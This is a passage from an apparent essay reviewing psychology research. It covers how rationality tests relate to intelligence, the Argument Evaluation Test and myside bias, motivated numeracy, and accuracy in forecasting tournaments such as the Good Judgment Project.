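Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and the city of Atlanta. About half had been to college, so the sample was less select than a group of students. Participants took ten tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and attention control, and four tests of rationality:

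- **Conjunction fallacy.** People read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as probable.
- **Stereotype base rates.** A sample contains 996 women and 4 men. People read a description of someone drawn at random who sounds stereotypically male, and say whether the person is more likely to be a man or a woman.
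- **Card selection.** Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. People pick the two cards that could reveal whether the rule is false. These are the A and the 7, but most people pick the A and the 4.
- **Diagnostic base rates.** People estimate, for example, the chance that a patient has skin cancer after a positive test, given how common the disease is and how accurate the test is.

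On average, people solved 0.74 of the ten card problems, fewer than the roughly 1.7 they would have solved by picking at random. They were drawn to a particular wrong answer rather than just guessing.

People who did better on everything else gave answers further from the truth on the test of diagnostic base rates. In the skin cancer example, the right answer is 67%, and a person who neglects the base rate says 99.5%. Someone with no idea who guesses 50% scores better than someone who understands half of the problem. This may partly explain the result, but other ways of scoring gave the same pattern, and Burgoyne and colleagues left the test out of their main analysis.

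They extracted one latent factor from the three remaining rationality tests and another from the ten ability tests. The two factors correlated at .54, so they shared 29% of their variance. A model in which they were the same trait fitted significantly worse. Because these are latent factors, the low reliabilities of the rationality tests (.46 to .69) don't explain why the correlation is below 1.

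Two pairs of rationality tests correlated more strongly than *g* alone would predict. The conjunction problems had a loading of .45 on the general factor and the stereotype problems .31, so if they shared only *g*, they would correlate at .14, the product of the two loadings. They actually correlated at .49. The conjunction and card problems correlated at .29, compared with a predicted .09.

So these tests have something in common besides *g*, but it may not be rationality in general. The conjunction and stereotype problems have almost the same format. In both, test-takers read about a person who fits a stereotype and judge which of two statements is more likely, and anyone who realises that the description is meant to mislead will do well on both. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may have inflated the common factor. The card problems look quite different, so their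 link to the conjunction problems is better evidence of a shared skill. But they contributed little to the common factor, which accounted for only 11% of the variance in the card problems, compared with 74% in the conjunction problems.

In a 2025 study in *Intelligence*, the University of Edinburgh psychologist Timothy Bates found no gap between rationality and intelligence, and he told Dolan (2025) that irrationality is "one of the best IQ tests available". Dolan's *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* reports that Bates analyzed data from 1,570 identical and fraternal twins in Brisbane, who had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test and tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and finding patterns in letters and numbers. He compared three models, in which reflection was separate from intelligence, partly overlapped with it, or fell entirely under *g*.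 *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, a summary by RiotIQ on a forum about intelligence testing, reports that the third model fitted best.

Researchers normally can't find a rationality factor with a single rationality test, because anything specific to that test looks like measurement error. Twin data partly solve this problem. If reflection had a genetic basis of its own, identical twins would resemble each other in reflection more than their general intelligence could explain. In the forum discussion *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, a reader of the paper's path diagram gives the genetic correlation between reflection and *g* as .93, which leaves little room for a separate genetic basis. But if one twin picked up a habit of checking answers and the other didn't, researchers still couldn't distinguish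 the effect of that habit from measurement error.

The same reader gives the reflection test's loading on *g* as .70, so *g* accounts for 49% of the variance in reflection scores, slightly more than for a typical mental test. If the test had a reliability of .70, *g* would account for about 70% of the reliable variance. The loading supports neither the claim that irrationality is low intelligence nor the claim that IQ tests miss rationality.

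| Source of the figure | Rationality measure | Ability measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART data in Ritchie | 20 subtests | Analogies, antonyms, word checklist | .695 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Eight reflection problems | Eight maths problems | .75 (.88 corrected) |
| Burgoyne and colleagues | Conjunction, stereotype and card problems | Ten tests of fluid intelligence, memory and attention | .54 between latent factors |
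| Bates's twin study | Cognitive Reflection Test | Vocabulary, numerical reasoning, sequences | .70 loading on *g* |

The higher figures come from rationality tests that resemble the ability tests they were compared with. Reflection problems are short pieces of arithmetic, and Meyer's and Bates's comparison tests both included mathematical reasoning. Knowledge of probability, science and money raises scores on the CART, and people who know a lot about these subjects usually have a large vocabulary too. Burgoyne and colleagues used rationality problems that need almost no calculation, and their ability tests required no knowledge beyond basic arithmetic. A person with a good memory and quick attention who had never come across the rules of probability could do well on all ten ability tests and badly on the conjunction problems.

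### Whether there is one rationality to measure

A single correlation between "rationality" and intelligence makes most sense if rationality tests all measure the same thing. Burgoyne and colleagues note that researchers who analyze such tests often find more than one factor. They cite, among others, Predrag Teovanović, Goran Knežević and Lazar Stankov, who in 2015 described their results as evidence against a one-factor theory of rationality.

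Erceg, Galić and Bubić (2022), in *Normative responding on cognitive bias tasks*, found one factor in each of two studies, but it was weak and explained only a modest part of the differences in performance. They concluded that tests of cognitive bias have "very little in common". They also compared the factor with fluid intelligence, personality, superstitious beliefs, peers' ratings of people's decisions, and several other measures. It correlated most strongly with numeracy and actively open-minded thinking. Stanovich would expect this mixture of an ability and a disposition, though numeracy is itself closely related to intelligence.

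Grimm and Richter (2024), in *Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 299 people on cognitive reflection, belief bias, ratio bias and puzzles that require considering several cases, and found a general factor as well as factors specific to each test. The CART groups all four as direct tests of resistance to miserly thinking, so Grimm and Richter were more likely to find a common factor than researchers who combine such tests with others on, say, overconfidence or anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on a person's estimate).

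These results don't count much against Stanovich and colleagues, who never expected a rationality equivalent of *g*. In the CART book, they point out that teaching someone to use base rates shouldn't make them more patient with money. But if the parts are nearly independent, a total "rationality quotient" is harder to interpret. Two people can get the same total for different reasons, and much of the correlation that does exist among the parts may come from intelligence.

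This is discouraging for open conceptual questions. If avoiding the conjunction fallacy does little to predict whether a person will be overconfident, it probably does even less to predict whether they will give a thought experiment the right weight.

### Predicting how people's lives go

A rationality test that predicted life outcomes better than an intelligence test would be useful whatever its factor structure. The best-known evidence comes from Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff, who published a test of adult decision-making competence in 2007. Burgoyne and colleagues report that scores on it correlated at .61 with a standard test of fluid intelligence and at .50 with reading comprehension. People with low scores also had more bad outcomes on a checklist of events such as bankruptcy, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence.

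This is the incremental validity that Ritchie found missing from the CART book. But the two tests correlate at .61, so the decision-making test could well be measuring intelligence that a single test of fluid intelligence missed. Bankruptcy also has causes other than bad decisions.

Studies of work and education find smaller gains. *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2021) combined seven samples with 1,508 people and found that cognitive reflection correlated with job performance at .28, or .36 after correction for unreliability. General intelligence correlated more strongly, at .44 in an earlier meta-analysis. Adding reflection to intelligence slightly improved predictions of job performance and hardly improved predictions of grades and training results. In two of the original studies, reflection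 accounted for an extra 1% and 3% of the variance in job performance. Some of the job performance data came from laboratory tasks, which are probably closer to a reasoning test than most real jobs are.

Grimm and Richter, by contrast, found that rational thinking predicted academic success beyond fluid intelligence among 191 students. They used four tests of rational thinking instead of one, which should give a better measure. But they controlled only for fluid intelligence, and success at university also depends on vocabulary and other learned knowledge. Otero and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing cognitive reflection with general intelligence, and found that it added little beyond general intelligence.

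### What these tests leave out

The CART deliberately excludes open questions. It tests rationality in the thin sense, which means choosing well given one's goals, rather than in the broad sense, which includes whether the goals themselves make sense. Scattered Thoughts notes that this restriction was meant to avoid unsolved philosophical problems. The CART also leaves out tasks on which experts still dispute the correct answer, such as tests of unrealistic optimism. Any test with an answer key would have to do the same, but as a result a person could get a perfect score without ever weighing one disputed consideration against another.

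Even some accepted answer keys contain an unstated judgment about how much a piece of evidence should count. In the problem with 996 women and 4 men, the key always gives the larger group as the answer. Women outnumber men 249 to 1, so a description should change the answer only if a man is more than 249 times as likely as a woman to fit it. Few stereotypes are that informative, but some descriptions could be. The test assumes the evidence has already been weighed, although weighing it is most of what people do in a debate about utilitarianism.

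The CART's format also gives people cues about which rule to apply. Scattered Thoughts reports one reader's finding that most of the questions make this clear to anyone with relevant training. The CART therefore tests maximal performance more than its designers intended.

A person who suspects that 10 cents is wrong only has to add up the two prices to check. The same habit of checking could plausibly have helped Carol, but there is no such check for Bob's question of how much the trolley intuition should count against utilitarianism. Meyer and colleagues could give people a second chance only because they knew who had answered wrong the first time.

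When a question has no answer key, a correlation with test scores can't by itself replace one. Many studies find that people who score higher on tests of cognitive reflection are less religious. This is evidence for atheism only if reflective people are better at judging open questions like whether God exists, and nobody has measured whether they are.

Most of the tests above correlate with cognitive ability, but Burgoyne and colleagues note that myside bias, the tendency to favor one's own opinions when evaluating claims, does not. This is a reason for caution in applying the results to open conceptual questions, because myside bias has much more opportunity to affect an answer about utilitarianism than one about the price of a ball.

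## Experiments on judging arguments against one's own opinion

Someone who supports gun control and calls an argument against it weak may have found a flaw, or may just dislike the conclusion. In 1997 Stanovich and West introduced the Argument Evaluation Test, which uses statistics to separate the influence of an argument's quality from that of the reader's prior opinion. A version of the test is now a subtest of the CART.

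### The Argument Evaluation Test

In each of the 23 items, a fictional person called Dale states a belief on a topic such as gun control or capital punishment and gives a reason for it. A critic objects, and Dale replies. Test-takers rate the strength of Dale's reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong), assuming its factual claims are correct. Separately, they rate how much they agree with Dale's belief.

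*How to test rationality?*, a thread on The Philosophy Forum, reproduces an item about a government project to develop a fuel-efficient jet engine. Dale wants the project to continue because it could save $1.5 billion over ten years. A critic points out that finishing it will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that it would be foolish to waste the $4 billion the government has already invested. That money is gone whether or not the project continues, so the reply doesn't answer the critic.

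Stanovich and West used the median rating of eight experts as their standard of quality. The median for the engine item was 1.5, which, with eight whole-number ratings, means that four experts chose "very weak" and four chose something higher. Some items have a median of 2.5, so the experts split evenly over whether the reply was weak or strong. One person in the thread compares this to a maths test whose answer key is the median of several mathematicians' conflicting answers. The comparison seems fair for the engine item, where Dale commits a well-known fallacy. But some replies are of middling strength, and for those 2.5 may be the right rating.

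Stanovich and West then ran a separate regression for each person, predicting that person's 23 ratings from two things:

$$\text{rating} = a + b_1 \times \text{experts' rating} + b_2 \times \text{agreement with Dale's belief}$$

They standardised the two weights to make them comparable, then used the weight on the experts' rating, *b*₁, as the person's score. On one item that *How to test rationality?* quotes from the original paper, the participants' average rating was 1.93, higher than the experts' median of 1.5. General leniency doesn't affect the score, so someone who rates everything half a point too high can still get a perfect one.

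Suppose that Erin and Frank hold the same opinions and rate the same four replies:

| Dale's reply | Experts' rating | Agreement with Dale's belief | Erin's rating | Frank's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for a belief they share | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Strong, for a belief they reject | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Weak, for a belief they share | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Weak, for a belief they reject | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

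Erin's weight on quality is .89 and her weight on prior belief is .45. Frank's weights are reversed. They differ only on the two replies where quality and prior belief conflict, so a test with few such items would hardly distinguish them.

A third person who rated the replies at random would have weights near zero on both quality and belief. This person would have no myside bias but would still score lower than Frank, so the score reflects both the ability to recognise a good argument and the ability to keep one's opinions out of the rating.

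Stanovich and West found that people with higher scores tended to have higher cognitive ability and to be more actively open-minded. Open-mindedness still predicted the score after they controlled for ability. In two later samples, of about 180 and 530 students, the score correlated with SAT results at .36 and .37, slightly above the .20 to .35 that Stanovich and West give for tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. The underlying correlation is probably stronger, because each score is a weight estimated from only 23 ratings, with a standard error of about .2, so much of the difference between two people's scores can be chance.

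### How researchers measure open-mindedness

The psychologist Jonathan Baron coined the term "actively open-minded thinking" in the 1980s, and Stanovich and West wrote the first widely used questionnaire for it in 1997. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "There is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues". According to Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, the questionnaire had grown to 41 items by 2007. The CART version has 30, and the latest has 13. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2023), in *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, use a narrower scale about whether people should revise their views in response to evidence.

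These questionnaires measure what people think good reasoning is, which may differ from how they reason. Someone can sincerely agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs but rarely do so themselves.

Liberals and less religious people also score higher. Some of this comes from the wording, because the correlations shrink when researchers remove the word "belief" from the items. But a correlation of .20 to .40 with liberalism remains, so a critic could suspect that the scale just measures agreement with liberal academics.

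Stanovich and Toplak tested this with claims that liberals were more likely to accept, such as the claim that Donald Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 assassination attempt against him. Belief in this claim correlated at .34 with liberalism and at −.15 with open-mindedness, even though liberalism and open-mindedness correlated positively with each other. More open-minded people also scored lower on both right-wing and left-wing authoritarianism, and were better at telling real conspiracies from false ones (*r* = .36). So the open-mindedness scale isn't simply a measure of liberalism. But more intelligent people may also be better at recognising false conspiracies, and these simple correlations don't separate the effect of open-mindedness from that of intelligence.

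### Myside bias and intelligence

Researchers isolate myside bias by comparing how people treat arguments for and against their own side. They then check whether the difference is smaller among more intelligent people.

In the 1980s David Perkins asked people to list arguments on an issue. More intelligent people listed more arguments overall, but intelligence was much less strongly related to the number they listed against their own position. Toplak and Stanovich followed this up in 2003 with questions such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs. Students wrote more arguments for their own side than for the other, and the size of this imbalance did not correlate with cognitive ability.

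Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments, some supporting their opinions and some contradicting them. People with higher verbal ability gave better criticisms of both kinds, but they were just as inclined as everyone else to be harsher on the experiments they disagreed with. This fits the Argument Evaluation Test, where a person can improve their score just by getting better at recognising good arguments.

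Stanovich and West had students rate arguments about abortion that experts considered about equally good. The students preferred arguments for their own side, and more able students did so just as much. Stanovich and West also looked at 15 opinions that vary with people's circumstances. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely to think that invading Iraq had made the United States safer. None of the 15 gaps in opinion was smaller in the more able group. These gaps are weaker evidence of bias than the ratings, since some people may have voted for Bush because they thought the invasion made them safer.

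In another experiment, American students read that a car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle in a crash. Some read about a German car in the United States, and 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Others read about the Ford Explorer in Germany, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. When asked whether the car should be allowed on the streets like other cars, 74% said no to the German car and 39% to the Explorer. Students above the median in intelligence showed the same bias as those below it.

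The two versions differed in more than the car's nationality. The German car was unnamed, while many of the students had probably ridden in an Explorer without coming to harm, which gave them a weak reason to doubt the statistic. But the more intelligent students were no better at disregarding it.

### Could the missing correlation be an artefact?

Range restriction can't easily explain the result, even though nearly all of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the general population. Students' SAT scores correlated at .41 to .47 with their ability to judge whether a conclusion follows logically when it conflicts with what they know. Student samples that varied enough to reveal that relationship should also have revealed a similar one with myside bias. Even if students' ability scores are only half as spread out as the general population's, a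 correlation of .05 among students implies a correlation of only about .10 in the general population.

Unreliable measurement is a more serious problem. Myside bias is measured as the difference between two ratings, which is usually less reliable than the ratings themselves. If each rating has a reliability of .70 and the two correlate at .50, their difference has a reliability of only .40. An observed correlation of .10 with a reliable intelligence test would then correspond to about .17 between the underlying traits. That is still small, and many of the observed correlations were practically zero. With these measures, researchers can rule out a strong relationship between intelligence and myside bias, but not a weak one.

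Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute the missing correlation to the instructions. In the logic problems, people are told, for example, that all things that are smoked are good for the health and that cigarettes are smoked, and must decide whether it follows that cigarettes are good for the health. They are instructed to suppose that the premises are true even if they seem false, which helps more able people suppress belief bias. Participants in the abortion and organ-selling studies got no such instruction, so greater processing power didn't help. The Argument Evaluation Test is more like the logic problems, because test-takers must not use their own beliefs.

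The explanation fits the three-part model, but logic problems differ from debates about abortion in many other ways, such as having a right answer. A better test would give people the same arguments with and without the warning.

A related result is harder to reconcile with Stanovich's theory. If differences in the reflective mind cause myside bias, more open-minded people should show less of it. In a 2008 study, West, Toplak and Stanovich gave 793 students logic problems of this kind and a set of probability and decision problems. Actively open-minded thinking predicted performance on both, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. But in two experiments with 1,484 students that Stanovich and West published in 2007, the size of students' myside bias had little relation to either cognitive ability or thinking dispositions. Myside bias may therefore depend more on how strongly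 someone feels about an issue than on what kind of thinker they are.

### The bias blind spot

In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich tested whether people with higher cognitive ability are better at noticing their own biases. They described common errors, such as neglecting base rates, and asked people how likely they and others were to make them. Most people thought they were less prone to these errors than others, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. The blind spot was no smaller among people with higher cognitive ability, and if anything it was larger.

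More able people do make some of these errors less often, so some of their confidence is justified. But the researchers also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. Asking people how biased they are is therefore a poor way to measure their bias, and a warning to watch for bias may not help people who think it applies only to others.

### Motivated numeracy

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and rate them as weaker. This bias could be stronger in intelligent people, because they are better at finding flaws in arguments they dislike.

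In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. Participants took a test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. The test included the three original cognitive reflection problems. Each participant then read a small table of results and said what it showed. The table was about either whether a new cream helped with skin rashes or whether cities that banned concealed handguns had less crime.

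*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with gun control (223 out of 298, or 75%) than of those without it (107 out of 128, or 84%). But the table was easy to misread as showing that gun control is harmful, because 223 is much larger than 107. Kahan and colleagues reversed the column headings for half of the participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

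Overall, 59% gave the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% about the gun ban. Numeracy helped Democrats a lot when the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime and hardly at all when it was that the ban increased crime. The reverse was true of Republicans. People whose politics fitted the correct answer were more likely to find it than those whose politics didn't, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

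Kahan and colleagues argue that people who can do the calculation do it only when their first impression is unwelcome. If the table seems to support their party, they skip the calculation. This saves effort and protects their standing in their group, since a mistaken belief about gun control harms an ordinary person much less than falling out with friends.

The crucial result is the 20-point increase, from 25 to 45. Its margin of error is 16 points either way, so the true increase could be as little as 4 points.

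Later researchers mostly found the partisan bias, but not that it increased with numeracy. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* reports motivated reasoning in general, but no sign that numerate people were more prone to it. In the best test so far, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested a large random sample of Americans on five contentious issues. People read the tables more accurately when the results suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the results suited them. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* notes that this study addressed concerns about earlier replications and still found no increase in bias with numeracy.

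Even the partisan bias doesn't always appear. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 people read similar tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did equally well on all four topics, although these were bitterly partisan in the United States.

### When it is reasonable to discount an argument

Rating an argument lower because one disagrees with its conclusion can be rational. Suppose Gina is 90% sure that banning concealed handguns reduces crime. She thinks that half of the studies on the subject are sound and get the right answer 90% of the time, and that the other half are no more accurate than a coin toss. If a new study finds that bans increase crime, she should lower the probability she gives to its being sound from 50% to 26%. If it had found that bans reduce crime, she should have raised that probability to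 62%. Gina would be correctly applying probability theory to what she already believes, though an experimenter who compared her two ratings would call her biased.

Gina should also become less sure about handgun bans after the unwelcome study, with her confidence falling from 90% to 79%. So whether people change their minds is more informative than their ratings alone. In one experiment on political arguments, people rated the arguments according to their existing opinions but then moved toward the side the evidence supported, and they moved further when the evidence was better.

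Tappin, Pennycook and Rand applied this objection to the research on motivated numeracy. Democrats and Republicans differ in their prior beliefs about gun control as well as in their party loyalty, so a gap between them doesn't prove that loyalty is distorting their reasoning. In three studies published in 2021, they controlled for prior factual beliefs. Party still had an effect of its own, but it was no stronger among more sophisticated thinkers. The influence of prior beliefs did tend to be stronger among them. Stagnaro and colleagues also found that the effect of party remained after they controlled for prior beliefs.

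The defence works better for tasks where background beliefs are relevant, such as Gina's judgment of whether to trust a study. Such beliefs are not relevant to whether Dale's reply answers the critic, or to which percentage in a table is larger, though a surprising result is a good reason to check the arithmetic again.

Whether such suspicion is justified also depends on where the prior belief comes from. If Gina's 90% is based on earlier research, she is right to be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. If she took it from her friends, she is making the same calculation from an unjustified starting point. On open conceptual questions, the two cases are hard to tell apart. A philosopher who is certain that it is wrong to push someone in front of a trolley may conclude that any argument for pushing must contain a mistake, even if they can't find it. That is a respectable way to reason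 if the intuition is trustworthy, but no earlier results show whether it is.

### What survives the objections

Recent work leaves little doubt that opinions affect how people rate arguments. *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports a study that measured people's beliefs about eight claims and had them rate arguments like those on social media. Prior beliefs affected the ratings more than the quality of the arguments did. FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists one successful replication, whose participants still rated good arguments above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration.

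It is less clear whether strong opinions also make people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) found in one analysis that people with stronger beliefs were better at it. They suspect this may be an artefact of the statistical model. But the result could be real, because someone with strong views on abortion, for example, has probably heard most of the arguments before.

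The idea that intelligence makes people more biased has not held up well. There is better evidence that intelligence doesn't make people much less biased. Several different designs agree on this, but most of the evidence comes from one research group and its students. Stagnaro and colleagues provide some support from a representative sample, though for numeracy rather than general intelligence. Correlations of about .36 with the Argument Evaluation Test suggest that intelligence does help people recognise the quality of an argument. Judgment will therefore appear to track intelligence more closely on tests that reward recognising good arguments than on tests that reward treating both sides alike.

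Researchers can measure how evenly people treat two sides of a question without knowing which side is right, so they could do it for open conceptual questions too. For example, they could ask utilitarians and their opponents to rate an objection to utilitarianism and an objection with the same structure to a rival theory. If the two groups consistently rated different objections higher, at least one group's opinions would be affecting its ratings. The researchers still wouldn't know which group it was, or whether its members had good reasons for their opinions.

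## Forecasting tournaments and the traits of accurate forecasters

Forecasting offers a way around this difficulty. If Gina and a friend disagree about whether crime will fall in a city that has just banned concealed handguns, each can state a probability, and a year later a researcher can check who was closer. Over many such questions, luck averages out and the remaining differences reflect skill. Participants in several large forecasting tournaments also took ability tests, so researchers can estimate how much of that skill is intelligence.

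### The Brier score

Forecasting researchers usually use a scoring rule that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, they take the difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't), square it, and add up the squares. With two possible outcomes, this simplifies to

$$\text{Brier score} = 2(1 - p)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. The best score is 0, the worst is 2, and someone who always says 50% gets .50. Suppose that Hugo and Iris forecast three events, two of which happen:

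| Event | Happened? | Hugo's forecast | Hugo's score | Iris's forecast | Iris's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president wins re-election | Yes | 90% | .02 | 67% | .22 |
| The central bank cuts rates | Yes | 60% | .32 | 67% | .22 |
| The ceasefire lasts until June | No | 30% | .18 | 67% | .89 |
| Average | | | .17 | | .44 |

Hugo did better, but squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If he had given the ceasefire a 95% chance, his average would have been .72, worse than saying 50% every time. The rule also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of .42 by saying so, .50 by saying 50%, and .60 by saying 100%.

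The score combines two skills. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events a person calls 67% likely happen about 67% of the time. Iris is perfectly calibrated, since two of her three events happened. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't, and Iris shows none. A third forecaster might say 60% for every event that happens and 40% for every event that doesn't. This forecaster would discriminate perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because the "60%" events happen every time. The forecaster would score .32 on each question.

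### Foxes and hedgehogs

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on a long study of professionals who gave probabilities for political events up to five years ahead. In 1988, for example, they considered whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. Mellers, Stone and colleagues write in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance.

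Some experts did better than others, and the difference had more to do with how they thought than with their credentials. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and explain as much as they can with it, and foxes, who know many small things and improvise. Foxes were less overconfident. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) put the correlation between a fox-like style and calibration at .30 to .35. Experts who used phrases like "on the other hand" in their explanations were also less overconfident. Those whom governments and journalists consulted most were more overconfident (*r* = .33).

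A committed utilitarian, who applies one principle to every moral question, is a hedgehog in this sense. In politics, that style is risky because events have many causes and no single theory covers them all. Ethics may be different. If there is one correct moral principle, a fox who keeps adding exceptions to it would be moving away from the truth.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched a forecasting tournament among five university-based teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the other four in each of the first two years.

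The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, who first took about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests. They then chose from a list of questions, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012, and could revise their forecasts until a question closed. Mellers and colleagues analyzed 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Their average Brier score was .30, compared with .53 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

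People could have improved their scores by choosing easy questions, so the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question. The correlations below use this adjusted measure, with signs reversed so that a positive correlation means an association with greater accuracy.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (updating) | .49 |
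| Working in a team | .30 |
| Time spent deliberating | .30 |
| Intelligence (three reasoning tests combined) | .22 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | .22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | .17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | .10 |

Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence in which people complete visual patterns, had the highest correlation with forecasting accuracy of any single intelligence test, at .23. The correlation for the Cognitive Reflection Test was .15.

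The project randomly assigned people to training and teams, so those two correlations reflect causal effects on accuracy. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from how often similar things have happened, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a later review of the project, reports that training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% each year. This is evidence that mindware, Stanovich's term for learned thinking tools, improves forecasting. Working in a team had a larger correlation with accuracy than intelligence did, so a forecaster's score partly reflects whether they worked in a team.

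### Which predictors held up together

Predictors can overlap, so Mellers and colleagues tested them together in regressions. With training and teamwork included, intelligence and political knowledge each still predicted accuracy, with standardised weights of .18 and .15. Actively open-minded thinking no longer predicted it, although it kept a small effect in a second analysis that modelled intelligence and knowledge as latent factors. When the researchers added forecasters' behaviour during the tournament, updating had by far the largest weight, at .45. All the predictors together correlated with accuracy at .64, compared with .31 for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness alone.

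Part of the link between frequent updating and accuracy is almost automatic. Most questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so people who keep revising make more forecasts when the answer is nearly clear. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Frequent updaters did more work and used new information, but their initial judgments were no better than other people's.

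This still fits Stanovich's theory fairly well. A tournament that lasts for months measures typical performance, since nobody tells forecasters to go back and rethink a question, so habits should matter a great deal. The weak result for open-mindedness is harder to reconcile with the theory. Correcting for the unreliability of both the questionnaire and the accuracy scores raises its correlation with accuracy only from .10 to about .13. Either the disposition matters little for forecasting, or people's descriptions of their own open-mindedness are a poor guide to whether they change their minds.

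The fox and hedgehog distinction also predicted accuracy poorly here. Forecasters who rated themselves as more fox-like were barely more accurate (*r* = .09). In later data from the project, Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of .08 using a longer questionnaire, but its reliability was only .31. Tetlock's original result concerned experts' calibration, but most participants in the project were reasonably well calibrated. The best forecasters stood out mainly for their discrimination, the ability to tell which events would happen. In the same later data, overall accuracy correlated at .71 with discrimination and .51 with calibration error.

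### How much the narrow sample matters

The correlation of .22 with intelligence is probably an underestimate for the general public, because the forecasters were a clever group. On a short version of Raven's matrices they averaged 8.6 out of 12, while a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto averaged 7.1. On the Cognitive Reflection Test they did about as well as students at MIT.

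The Raven's test had a reliability of .71 and the accuracy scores .88, so the observed correlation of .23 corresponds to roughly .29 between the underlying traits. If the forecasters' abilities were two-thirds as spread out as the general population's, the correlation in the whole population would be about .41, and intelligence would account for about a sixth of the differences in forecasting skill. If they were half as spread out, the correlation would be about .52, and intelligence would account for about a quarter of the differences. Nobody knows the actual spread.

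Intelligence also mattered less as the tournament went on. The correlation between Raven's scores and accuracy fell from .22 on the first 50 questions to .10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice may level out differences in ability, at least among people who are all fairly able. Forecasters could learn this way because they constantly received Brier scores and rankings. Philosophers get no such feedback, so the earlier correlation may be more relevant to open conceptual questions.

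### How stable accuracy is

Forecasters' accuracy was quite consistent across questions, which would not happen if success were luck. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining questions, which covered nearly two years, the gap between the groups averaged more than half a standard deviation.

Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split each person's questions into two halves, and accuracy on the two halves correlated at .74. Leaderboard positions correlated less across years, at only .37 between the second and third years and .44 between the third and fourth. Random halves come from the same period, so a person's motivation and free time are the same for both. Leaderboard positions also depended on which questions people skipped, because the project filled the gaps with the median score. Even so, forecasting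 skill looks less durable than intelligence, which is fairly stable from childhood to old age.

### Superforecasters

At the end of each year, the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, together in elite teams. Some people selected on one year's results should turn out to have been merely lucky. If ranks correlate at .40 from year to year, a group that averaged 2.4 standard deviations above the mean should fall to about 1 the next year. Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023) report in *Good judgment* that the superforecasters instead improved, and take this as a sign of skill. But their stimulating teammates and flattering title may also have raised their accuracy.

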